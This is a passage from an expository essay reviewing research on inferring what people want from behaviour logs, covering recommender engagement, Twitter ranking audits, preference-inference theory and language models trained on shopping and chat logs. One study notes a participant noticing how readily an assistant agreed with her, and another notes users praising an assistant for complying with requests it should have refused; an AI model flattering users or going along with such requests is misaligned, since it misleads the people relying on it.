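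An earlier analysis of Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), estimates that replacing the current system with one that recommended popular titles would reduce viewing activity by 12%. It attributes most of the benefit of recommendations to good matching rather than to merely showing people a title. This gives some support to premise 6 because it suggests that people often choose a recommended title because it suits them. However, the 12% comes from a statistical model and compares two kinds of recommendation.

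### Users who steer the algorithm

The platform influences people who are only trying to find or watch something. Some users also change their behaviour deliberately because they know an algorithm is learning from it.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a music player they had built (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no such information. In fact, the player chose songs at random for everyone.

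People who thought ratings counted liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted. The songs came from the same random pool, so a difference in taste can't explain the gap. An analyst who used the number of likes to measure enjoyment would conclude that the first group enjoyed the music much more.

The researchers had also told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm what they liked.

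Participants may have behaved this way to please the researchers, especially when the instructions mentioned likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people in the listening-time group gave fewer ratings than people who had no information, although the listening-time instructions didn't mention ratings. The people who expected recommendations also used the player's other buttons more, although nobody had told them those buttons mattered.

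This is a good reply, but one result doesn't fit it well. If people were steering the algorithm for their own benefit, information about how it worked should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of that, which they call surprising. The safest conclusion is that people's beliefs about an algorithm change what they do, but it is less certain how carefully they plan it.

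In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did something similar on real platforms. Some browse in a private window or keep separate accounts for different moods, which keeps part of their behaviour out of their main history. Organised groups have stronger reasons to behave strategically. Lazer and colleagues describe political campaigns and companies that tried to make their candidate or product trend on Twitter because they knew the news media were watching.

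Other participants ignore things they like, for fear of getting too much of the same. The tremor patient might avoid a page about Parkinson's disease, even though he badly wants to read it, because he doesn't want to see the word every time he opens his phone. His log would then look like that of someone who saw the link and wasn't interested.

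## Whether behaviour shows what a person would want on reflection

Premise 7 is that the person would endorse what they did. If so, an assistant can serve people by giving them more of whatever they choose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this assumption with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

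### Two selves and one session length

Kleinberg and colleagues model someone watching a feed of videos or posts as two decision-makers. A reflective self gets the value and decides whether to visit at all. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the person moves on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. The model has four quantities:

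- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the person could have done with that time instead.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

Once the reflective self has had enough, the person leaves after the first item that fails to hook them. An average session therefore has $1/(1-q)$ items that the person wanted, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that they didn't. Each wanted item brings a net gain of $v-W$, and each unwanted one costs $W$:

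$$\text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the benefit would be negative, the person stays away. The table starts with a feed where $v=2$ and $W=1$, and changes it in two ways.

| | Original feed | More tempting items | Items that stay interesting for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| $p$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wanted items | 5 | 5 | 8 |
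| Unwanted items | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Session length | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Benefit to the user | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five items to eight, but the first cuts the user's benefit by more than half, while the second raises it by more than half. A company that measured only session length would count them as equally successful. The company in this model wants only to benefit its users, but it goes wrong because it treats time spent as a measure of benefit.

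If the company makes the first feed more tempting, sessions get longer until $p$ reaches about 0.83, where the average session has ten items and no net benefit. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

More tempting content isn't always worse for people, because it may also be more valuable. Suppose that $v$ rises with temptation, so that $v=2+p$. As temptation increases, the user's benefit grows from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when sessions average 6.2 items, and then falls, reaching zero at 14.5 items. Longer sessions therefore go with greater benefit only up to the peak, and you can't tell from session length alone where the peak is.

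Sessions can also get longer without any temptation, as when a series of instructional videos takes an hour to explain what one short video could. If $q$ rises to 0.9 but $v$ falls to 1.3, the user watches ten items instead of five and gets a benefit of 3 instead of 5. Burying the pharmacy's opening hours in an article has the same effect.

### What it costs to correct an algorithm

A user who dislikes what a feed has learned about them can try to change it by behaving differently, as many participants in Cen and colleagues' music experiment seem to have done. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user has to plan for this to be worth the effort.

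In one of the paper's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. The service benefits when she listens longer, so it will recommend the singer unless she gives it a reason not to.

Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to her and one of the singer's is worth 8. In the hardest case, other users' habits favour the singer so strongly that she has to refuse the singer completely. Refusing costs her 8 now and gains her 2 on every later recommendation. If she values each step at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before it, refusing is worthwhile when

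$$\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma}>\frac{8}{1-\gamma},$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be above 0.8. Shirali converts this into a planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here is five recommendations. If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would be ten. Correcting the algorithm therefore takes the most patience when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, although that is also when failing to correct it costs the least.

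If she plans less far ahead than this, she accepts every recommendation of the singer. A fan who really wants to hear the singer while working would do the same, so the service can't learn from their choices that one of them would prefer something else.

A button for showing disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Let $\ell$ be the time she spends on a calm recommendation divided by the time she spends on one of the singer's, and let $c$ be the cost of pressing the button. The horizon becomes

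$$\frac{10-(8\ell-c)}{10-8}.$$

If $\ell=0.5$ and $c=1$, it falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she can press it to get her message across and still accept almost half of the singer's recommendations, instead of giving up the singer entirely.

These results come from a mathematical model with two kinds of content. It assumes that users know what each kind is worth to them and that the service knows how each type of user behaves. Real users have to work out both what they like and how the algorithm will respond, so their task is probably harder than in the model.

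### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

The best evidence of a gap between what people respond to and what they say they want comes from an audit of Twitter (now X), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed.

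Participants then read all the posts in random order. For each one, they answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The table gives the differences between the posts selected by Twitter's ranking and the newest posts, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with the newest posts |
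|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

The last two rows bear most directly on premise 7. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking kept people on the site longer than the newest-first order did. But people in the audit only slightly preferred the posts it chose, and they liked its political choices less. Engagement is therefore of some use as a guide to what people want, but it is a poor guide for politics.

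Milli and colleagues also simulated a third ranking. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty posts as 1 if the person wanted such posts, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want them, then kept the ten with the highest scores. With this ranking, there was less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, both in the posts and among readers, than with Twitter's. The posts were also less partisan and less hostile.

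The fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers also saw fewer posts from the other side, and their feelings about the two sides did not differ measurably from those under Twitter's ranking. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side.

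The simulation could only choose from about twenty posts, and Twitter's algorithm had picked roughly half of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Their answers are probably closer to considered preferences than clicks are, but they aren't the same, because someone answering questions about twenty posts in a row isn't reflecting very deeply.

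A newer audit suggests that some actions reflect people's values much better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the posts with the values each person claimed to hold. On a scale from 1 (the same order of importance) to −1 (the reverse order), the accounts people followed scored 0.30, while the values that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts' posts scored −0.15.

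| Action | Match with Democrats' stated values | Match with Republicans' stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. Code that the company published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so an angry reply could bring more posts of the kind that provoked it. Epstein and colleagues think this may explain why the algorithm's choices fitted Democrats' values worse than Republicans'. They haven't tested this experimentally, and replies made up under 7% of the recorded actions, but the general pattern is plausible. Following an account is a deliberate choice and seems to be better evidence of what someone values than a quick reaction.

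### Are stated preferences any better?

A defender of premise 7 can reply that what people say is also biased. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. For example, someone may ask for documentaries because it sounds better than asking for gossip. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

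The defender can add that overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, rather than find, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. The tremor patient let videos play for forty minutes to avoid thinking about Parkinson's disease. An assistant that stopped them after ten minutes might say it was serving his better self. But no doctor was available at nine in the evening, and distraction may have been a sensible way to get through the evening. If he regrets the videos a week later, he may be judging that evening with information he didn't have at the time.

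These objections show that an assistant shouldn't treat a survey answer as the truth about a person, but they don't support premise 7, because bias in what people say doesn't make their clicks more accurate. Ranking by clicks also gives the impulsive self more influence than the reflective one. The charge of paternalism is strong when a service secretly overrides people's choices, but much weaker when it offers a break reminder they can turn off. When someone's words and actions conflict, the most respectful response is usually to point out the conflict and let them decide.

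### Would unlimited data settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a perfect log of what the patient would do in every possible situation, including those that have never arisen, wouldn't determine what he wants.

They describe a person in two parts. The reward function, $R$, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. The planner, $g$, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The analyst knows the behaviour, $\pi$, and is looking for a pair that produces it:

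$$g(R)=\pi.$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of wants.

The autoplayed videos have at least three readings of this kind.

| | Score for watching | Score for stopping | How he chooses | What he does |
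|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to watch | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Watches |
| He wants to stop | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Watches |
| He doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Always lets videos play | Watches |

An assistant that accepted the first reading would find him more videos, while one that accepted the second would turn autoplay off. No further observation of him can show which reading is right. If he turns autoplay off himself the next evening, the first reading implies that he wanted it off, and the second implies that he wanted it on and again did the opposite. In the click model with four results, by contrast, showing C or D near the top would have resolved the ambiguity.

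Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second reading, though absurd, can't be ruled out by preferring simpler readings. They measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. Turning the first reading into the second takes only two minus signs, one in front of the scores and one in front of the planner. The same change can be made to any reading, however sensible, so every account of what someone wants has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple.

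The three readings in the table are also close to the simplest possible. Any full account of the patient has to reproduce his behaviour, and these add very little to a plain description of it. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which any chosen reading is very short.)

Most people would describe the evening differently. They might say he wanted to sleep, he was frightened, and autoplay made it easier to continue than to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an account like this is much more complex, because it has to specify how strongly each influence affects him in every situation. Their evidence includes how much people disagree about what counts as rational. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the silly readings over the sensible one. Even if they are wrong, the sensible reading is no simpler than its mirror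 image.

The ambiguity can lead an assistant to serve a person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that however an assistant acts without knowing what the person wants, there is some possible set of wants for which it falls short by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree, which is an obvious objection to the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone, perhaps including that people rarely do the exact opposite of what they want. Under the theorem, an assistant that starts with good assumptions of this sort can still reach the right answer, but it can't learn them all from the log.

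The same is true of what people say, because speaking is also behaviour. If the patient tells an assistant "I wish I'd gone to bed", the mirror-image reading implies he is glad he didn't. His words count as evidence only if the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable and much safer than assuming that people want whatever they do.

### Modelling temptation and ignorance

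*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how much an analyst can infer by making assumptions about how people choose explicit. It models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation, and uses their choices to infer what they probably want.

Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away loses value in proportion to

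$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. With $k=1$, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, because the second is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by $3.44 to $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the same person will switch and take the $100.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops there instead. If she had preferred doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Her route makes more sense if she preferred the café and didn't foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be up close. Beth takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop, which suggests she knew she might give in.

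False beliefs could also explain Beth's route. If a noodle shop along it is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The software evaluates all these possibilities jointly and assigns each one a probability.

In another test, someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that didn't account for temptation implied that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which did, gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café. This shows that the more frequent choice needn't be the preferred one, though 59% is not much above 50%.

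The method works only because it makes several assumptions:

- People tend to choose what they value more, apart from random errors and the biases in the model. This excludes the mirror-image reading from the start.
- The biases come from a short list. A person in the model either doesn't discount the future, or discounts it and fails to foresee the effect, or discounts it and does foresee the effect. The list has no place for someone who watches videos because he is frightened.
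- Every value within a chosen range is equally likely before the analyst sees any choices. The 59% depends on these starting points, and it rose when the researchers made large random errors less likely.

To test whether the model's conclusions were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. They favoured explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. But the participants had already seen episodes suggesting a preference for the café, which made those explanations easier to reach. Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody could check what they wanted. The experiment shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Shared intuitions can still be wrong, since in Verberne and colleagues' study of search queries, outsiders mostly agreed with one another more than with the person who had typed the query.

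Even so, explicit models can make better use of a log. Suppose the patient is equally likely to be someone who enjoys the videos or would rather sleep but gives in, and that 90% of the first group and 60% of the second would let the videos run for forty minutes. The evening's log then makes it 60% likely that he enjoys them. The next night he leaves his phone in another room, which 5% of the first group and 30% of the second would do. The probability that he enjoys the videos falls to 20%. An action that restricts a person's later choices, like Beth's detour, can be more informative than many evenings of watching.

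A different kind of model is needed for people who are still learning. Someone new to cooking may choose bad recipes because they can't yet recognise good ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches a learner improve and tries to infer what the learner is aiming for. They prove that some methods have guarantees when the learner improves in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. The observer must therefore make assumptions about how people learn as well as about their biases.

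### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

An analyst who accepts a few reasonable assumptions can test them, for example by randomly varying a service's design. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into a feed. A break should make little difference to people who still want to watch, but it gives those watching on impulse a chance to leave. If many people leave immediately after a break, the feed is probably moreish. Autoplay works in the opposite direction. If turning it on greatly increases viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affects science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

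The number of visitors is also useful. In the earlier example with $v=2$ and $q=0.8$, the original feed attracts anyone whose alternative is worth less than 2 per item. After the company raises $p$ to 0.75, the feed attracts only people whose alternative is worth less than 1.25. The remaining sessions are longer, so a company that counted only minutes per visit would not notice that people with better alternatives had stopped coming.

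These tests still depend on an assumption about what the design change does. A break might drive people away because it is annoying, even if they wanted to continue. In the Netflix experiment, people watched less without autoplay, perhaps because some of their usual viewing was impulsive, or perhaps because they would have enjoyed another episode but couldn't be bothered to start it. Asking people can help separate these explanations. Kleinberg and colleagues propose comparing survey answers with session lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

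Later searches sometimes reveal why a person made an earlier one. If someone searches for stomach pain in March and types "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer" in July, researchers can use the second search to interpret the first. The literature review *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* summarises a 2016 study in which Paparrizos, White and Horvitz used later searches in this way. They searched the Bing logs of 9.2 million English-speaking users in the United States for people whose searches suggested that they had pancreatic cancer, then checked those people's earlier searches for warning signs. Their method detected 5% to 15% of cases, with a false-alarm rate that the review calls "extremely low".

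The false-alarm rate has to be extremely low because the disease is rare. Suppose 100 people in a million have undiagnosed pancreatic cancer and the method detects 10 of them.

| False alarms among healthy people | Healthy people flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 50% |

Even at the lowest rate, the method would miss 90 of the 100 patients and frighten ten healthy people. But earlier detection might still help some of the ten patients it finds.

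The study is good evidence that a long search history can contain information about a hidden fact, but whether someone has cancer is easier to infer than most goals. A person either has cancer or doesn't, and a diagnosis gives them a strong reason to search for it by name. Few people type a motive such as "I watched those videos because I was frightened". The researchers also identified patients from their searches rather than from medical records, so someone looking up a relative's illness, as Thelma Arnold did for her friends, could have been counted as a patient.

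When the log doesn't show what people would want on reflection, researchers can ask them later. Singer and colleagues matched Wikipedia readers' stated reasons for reading to the server logs, but they asked while people were still reading. Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose collecting people's later reflections alongside their browsing data, as they did in a small study where a related email prompted people to give second ratings.

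The browser extension covers only nine subjects, such as travel and shopping, where an answer is likely to lead to a decision. When users are asked for the second rating, they see the original conversation again. They are also asked to share their browsing history from the period in between, which stays on their computer unless they agree.

Users changed their ratings of relevance and clarity as well as trust. In the 71 conversations they rated twice, they lowered the relevance rating in 36 and raised it in 18, and they lowered the clarity rating in 29 and never raised it. Browsing history sometimes helped explain a change. One participant discussed a school project with an assistant, then read several research papers and decided that the answer had been more relevant than it first seemed. Without the second rating, an analyst might have taken the visits to those papers as a sign that the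 answer had failed.

A system like this will miss many outcomes. The extension compares the words in an email with those in the conversation, and prompts the user only if more than half of all the distinct words appear in both. A related message in different words won't trigger it, nor will anything that happens offline. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can also bias later ratings. Asking people for ratings can change their opinions too. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the assistant agreed with her, and she had become more sceptical of its praise.

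## What models trained on these records have learned

Ratings that people give in hindsight are rare in training data because somebody has to go back and ask for them. Most of the models in this section were trained on actions, follow-up messages or quick reactions, with no separate record of what the person wanted. Such a model can score well by predicting what people did, even if it would predict their reasons incorrectly.

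### Predicting a shopper's next action

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict what an online shopper will do next. The data came from 31,865 Amazon sessions by 3,526 people who had opted into a trial feature and agreed to data collection. Shoppers made a purchase at the end of 4,432 sessions (14%) and left without buying in the rest.

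At each step, a model received a simplified text version of the current page and the session history. It then had to predict the shopper's next click or search, or that the shopper would close the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the wording of any search. Prompted models, which had instructions but no training on the log, were right at most 11.86% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 17.26% after training on the log.

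The researchers also measured how well each model predicted whether a session would end in a purchase. They used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted purchases that really happened, with recall $R$, the share of real purchases that the model predicted:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best prompted model scored 20.01% and the trained Qwen model 33.86%. If 14% of the test sessions ended in a purchase, a program that always predicted a purchase would have 14% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 24%. So the prompted models probably did worse than that program, and the trained model did only moderately better.

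The prompted models also bought more often than people did. They tended to stick with the first search and apply filters, while real shoppers searched an average of 2.82 times per session and rarely used filters. When one shopper typed "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the trained model predicted the correction, but Claude, one of the prompted models, predicted a click on a product.

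Lu and colleagues suspect that the bias towards buying comes from the tests developers use for AI agents, which reward completing a task. A model with this bias would treat people who are only exploring as if they had decided to buy.

The 17.26% figure understates how well the models did, because a search with the same meaning but different wording counts as an error. The models also couldn't see the product photos that shoppers use to decide. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show what current models can do.

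### Who wrote the reasons

The training data paired each action with a reason written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not by the shopper. The model was given the page and the action, along with recordings of a few real shoppers thinking aloud as examples. For a click on the "4 stars and up" filter, it might write that the shopper wants comfortable clothes and is therefore looking for high ratings. But the real shopper may have been buying a present and had no idea whether it would be comfortable.

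Adding these invented reasons raised the trained Qwen model's accuracy in predicting the next action from 16.67% to 17.26%, and its F1 on purchases from 26.92% to 33.86%. A smaller Llama model's next-action accuracy rose much more, from 9.31% to 15.77%. The reasons may help by drawing attention to relevant parts of the page, which they could do even if they were false. Lu and colleagues say they didn't intend the reasons to reproduce shoppers' actual thinking. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to predict shopping a little better, but the shoppers' true intent remained unknown.

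Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPERA*, came closer by asking shoppers about their reasons. They recruited people who planned to buy something on Amazon in the following weeks, and 51 of them contributed sessions over four weeks. A browser extension recorded their actions and, after certain kinds of action, had an 8% chance of asking why they had done it. Participants also completed a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits.

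The full dataset has 28,904 actions but only 604 reasons. The version used for testing, which leaves out scrolling and other actions that were hard to model, has 5,856 actions and 207 reasons, or about two reasons for every five sessions. The true reason, as far as people can report it, is therefore known for under 4% of the actions in that version.

The researchers gave four prompted models each shopper's history, with and without the reasons. The table shows how often the models predicted the exact next action without survey information.

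| Model | With shoppers' earlier reasons | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 15.74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.08% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.76% |

The paper concludes that removing the reasons made most results worse, but on this measure two models got slightly worse and two got slightly better. GPT-4.1 lost more on other measures, such as predicting how a session would end. The data contained so few reasons that most sessions probably had none to remove, so the test can't show how much a full set of true reasons would help.

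These models also rarely predicted that a shopper would leave. Shoppers left without buying 40 times in the test data, while GPT-4.1 predicted 29 departures, DeepSeek-R1 predicted five, and the other two models predicted none.

### Training a model to imitate one shopper

Several of the same researchers then trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on the OPeRA data in *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). When prompted without this training, the model predicted 7.32% of next actions correctly. Training it to copy the recorded actions raised this to 35.14%, and further training that rewarded correct predictions raised it to 39.58%.

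The survey information seems to have helped the model tell shoppers apart. Accuracy fell slightly, to 37.80%, when the researchers left the survey information out, and much further, to 28.94%, when they gave the model another person's. An assistant that stores wrong guesses about people in its memory may therefore do worse than one that stores none.

When the researchers used rewards without first training the model to copy real actions, accuracy was only 24.72%, and the model never predicted that a shopper would leave. They attribute this to the model favouring common, easy actions. The size of the rewards probably contributed too. A correctly predicted departure earned 1 point, while most correctly predicted clicks earned 1,000 and a wrong click carried no penalty. If there is a 95% chance that the shopper will leave and a 1% chance that she will click a particular product, predicting the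 departure earns an average of 0.95 points and predicting the click earns 10. The rewards therefore encourage the model to predict another click even when the shopper is almost certainly finished.

The reasons in this training data also came mostly from Claude, which wrote them for the thousands of cases where the shopper hadn't given one. The model had to write a reason before each predicted action, but the reward depended only on the action and the format. If the model predicted that a shopper would click the cheapest kettle because she was short of money, it received the full reward for the click even if she wanted a spare for the office. Training can therefore make a model much better at predicting behaviour without rewarding it for getting the motive right.

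### Describing a person from a log

Some systems turn a log into a written description of the user, called a persona. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large Korean online service, a shopping site, and the search log AOL published in 2006. A language model summarised each day's actions as a list of apparent intents. A second model grouped these into a few personas and listed the evidence for each. For the Korean service, this condensed an average of 291 log entries per person into about five personas.

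The researchers trained the second model to write personas that fitted the evidence. Before training, it described one user as a "practical homemaker and household manager". Afterwards, it wrote "household shopper with frequent Costco use", which relies on fewer assumptions about the person's life.

Other language models scored each persona's "truthfulness" from 0 to 1, based on how well the log supported it. On the Korean data, the trained model's personas scored 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. They also better predicted what people would look at the following week. On average, for 74% of personas, the hundred items that best matched the description included something the user went on to view, compared with 64% for the best alternative.

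Neither test checks whether the persona is true of the person, because nobody asked the users. Thelma Arnold, whom reporters identified from the AOL log, looked up medical conditions for her friends. A persona describing her as "a woman with several health problems" might get a high truthfulness score, since many of her searches would support it. It would also predict her later searches well, because she would probably keep looking up her friends' illnesses. The description "often looks up medical conditions" would be just as useful for prediction without specifying who was ill.

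### Learning from complaints in a chat

A chat log should be a better source than a list of clicks, because users sometimes say what was wrong with an answer. Liu and colleagues looked for such feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two public chat collections. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

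They then tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. For each answer that drew a complaint, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, wrote two replacements, one from the original request alone and one after also seeing the old answer and the complaint. If a user had asked for a chart and then complained that the vertical axis had no label, only the second replacement could address the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with one kind of replacement or the other.

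The resulting models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, which are fairly short and were written for testing, and 500 longer, more complex questions from real users in WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers, and higher scores are better on both tests.

| Conversations and model | Short questions, request only | Short questions, with complaint | Long questions, request only | Long questions, with complaint |
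|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already specify what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

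Another problem is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the corrected answer is right for that person. A model trained to give this answer to the original request would learn to offer vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

Errors in finding the complaints probably mattered too. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify feedback. On their hand-labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it missed almost two-thirds of the real cases. The researchers also couldn't ask users what they wanted, so they had to infer it from these messages.

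In the same study, training on real conversations helped even without the complaints. Mistral's score on the long questions rose from −19 to 56 after training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen WildChat requests. Most of that gain presumably came from copying a better model, but users supplied the realistic questions that the better model answered.

The researchers had mixed results when they trained models directly on users' reactions, making answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. With WildChat data, this raised Mistral's score on the long questions from −19 to 12 but lowered Vicuna's from 26 to 24. Praise can also mislead as a signal, because some users, especially in the LMSYS collection, praised the assistant for going along with requests it should have refused.

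### Do automated judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest. They think feedback appears weak because it is evaluated using language models as judges, which can miss errors that users noticed.

To test this, they took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had a large model plant errors in them. For example, a command to delete inactive users from a database might lose the condition "inactive" and delete everyone. The model also wrote the kind of message a user might send about the error. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve each answer with and without this message.

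The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. They first used a model to remove feedback that reflected personal taste, such as the request for a vegan recipe. This removed about half of the feedback they had found.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed without feedback | 86% | under 50% |
| Planted errors fixed with feedback | 96% | about 80% |
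| Real complaints resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaints resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |

In a smaller test, telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors it fixed by about 10 percentage points, compared with 32 points when the message explained the solution.

A judge model then compared the two revised answers without seeing the feedback. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, a good judge should always prefer it. In those cases, the judge preferred the large model's corrected answer only 55% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time for real complaints.

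This seems to be because models tend to overlook the same errors when judging as when revising. When the large model was the judge, it picked the small model's corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could have fixed without help, and 72% for errors it would have needed feedback to fix. A user who notices an error the model overlooks is supplying information the model lacks.

The evidence is strong for the planted errors, which involved no real users, because the researchers knew what was wrong. It is weaker for the real conversations, where the user's true intent was unknown and another model judged whether an answer had resolved the complaint. That model's verdicts agreed well with human checks on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24), so some of its apparent mistakes on the real complaints may have been correct.

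The finding also explains only part of what Liu and colleagues observed. They used a model as a judge to compare the two kinds of replacement answer. On LMSYS, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the judge was shown the complaint and 19% when it wasn't. Some of that gap could easily be due to what the judge misses without the complaint. But the training results came from new questions unrelated to the original complaints, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only the revision of answers, not training. Their results show that a complaint can help repair the answer it refers to, but it is less certain that it teaches a model to answer other people better.

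### Mouse and eye movements

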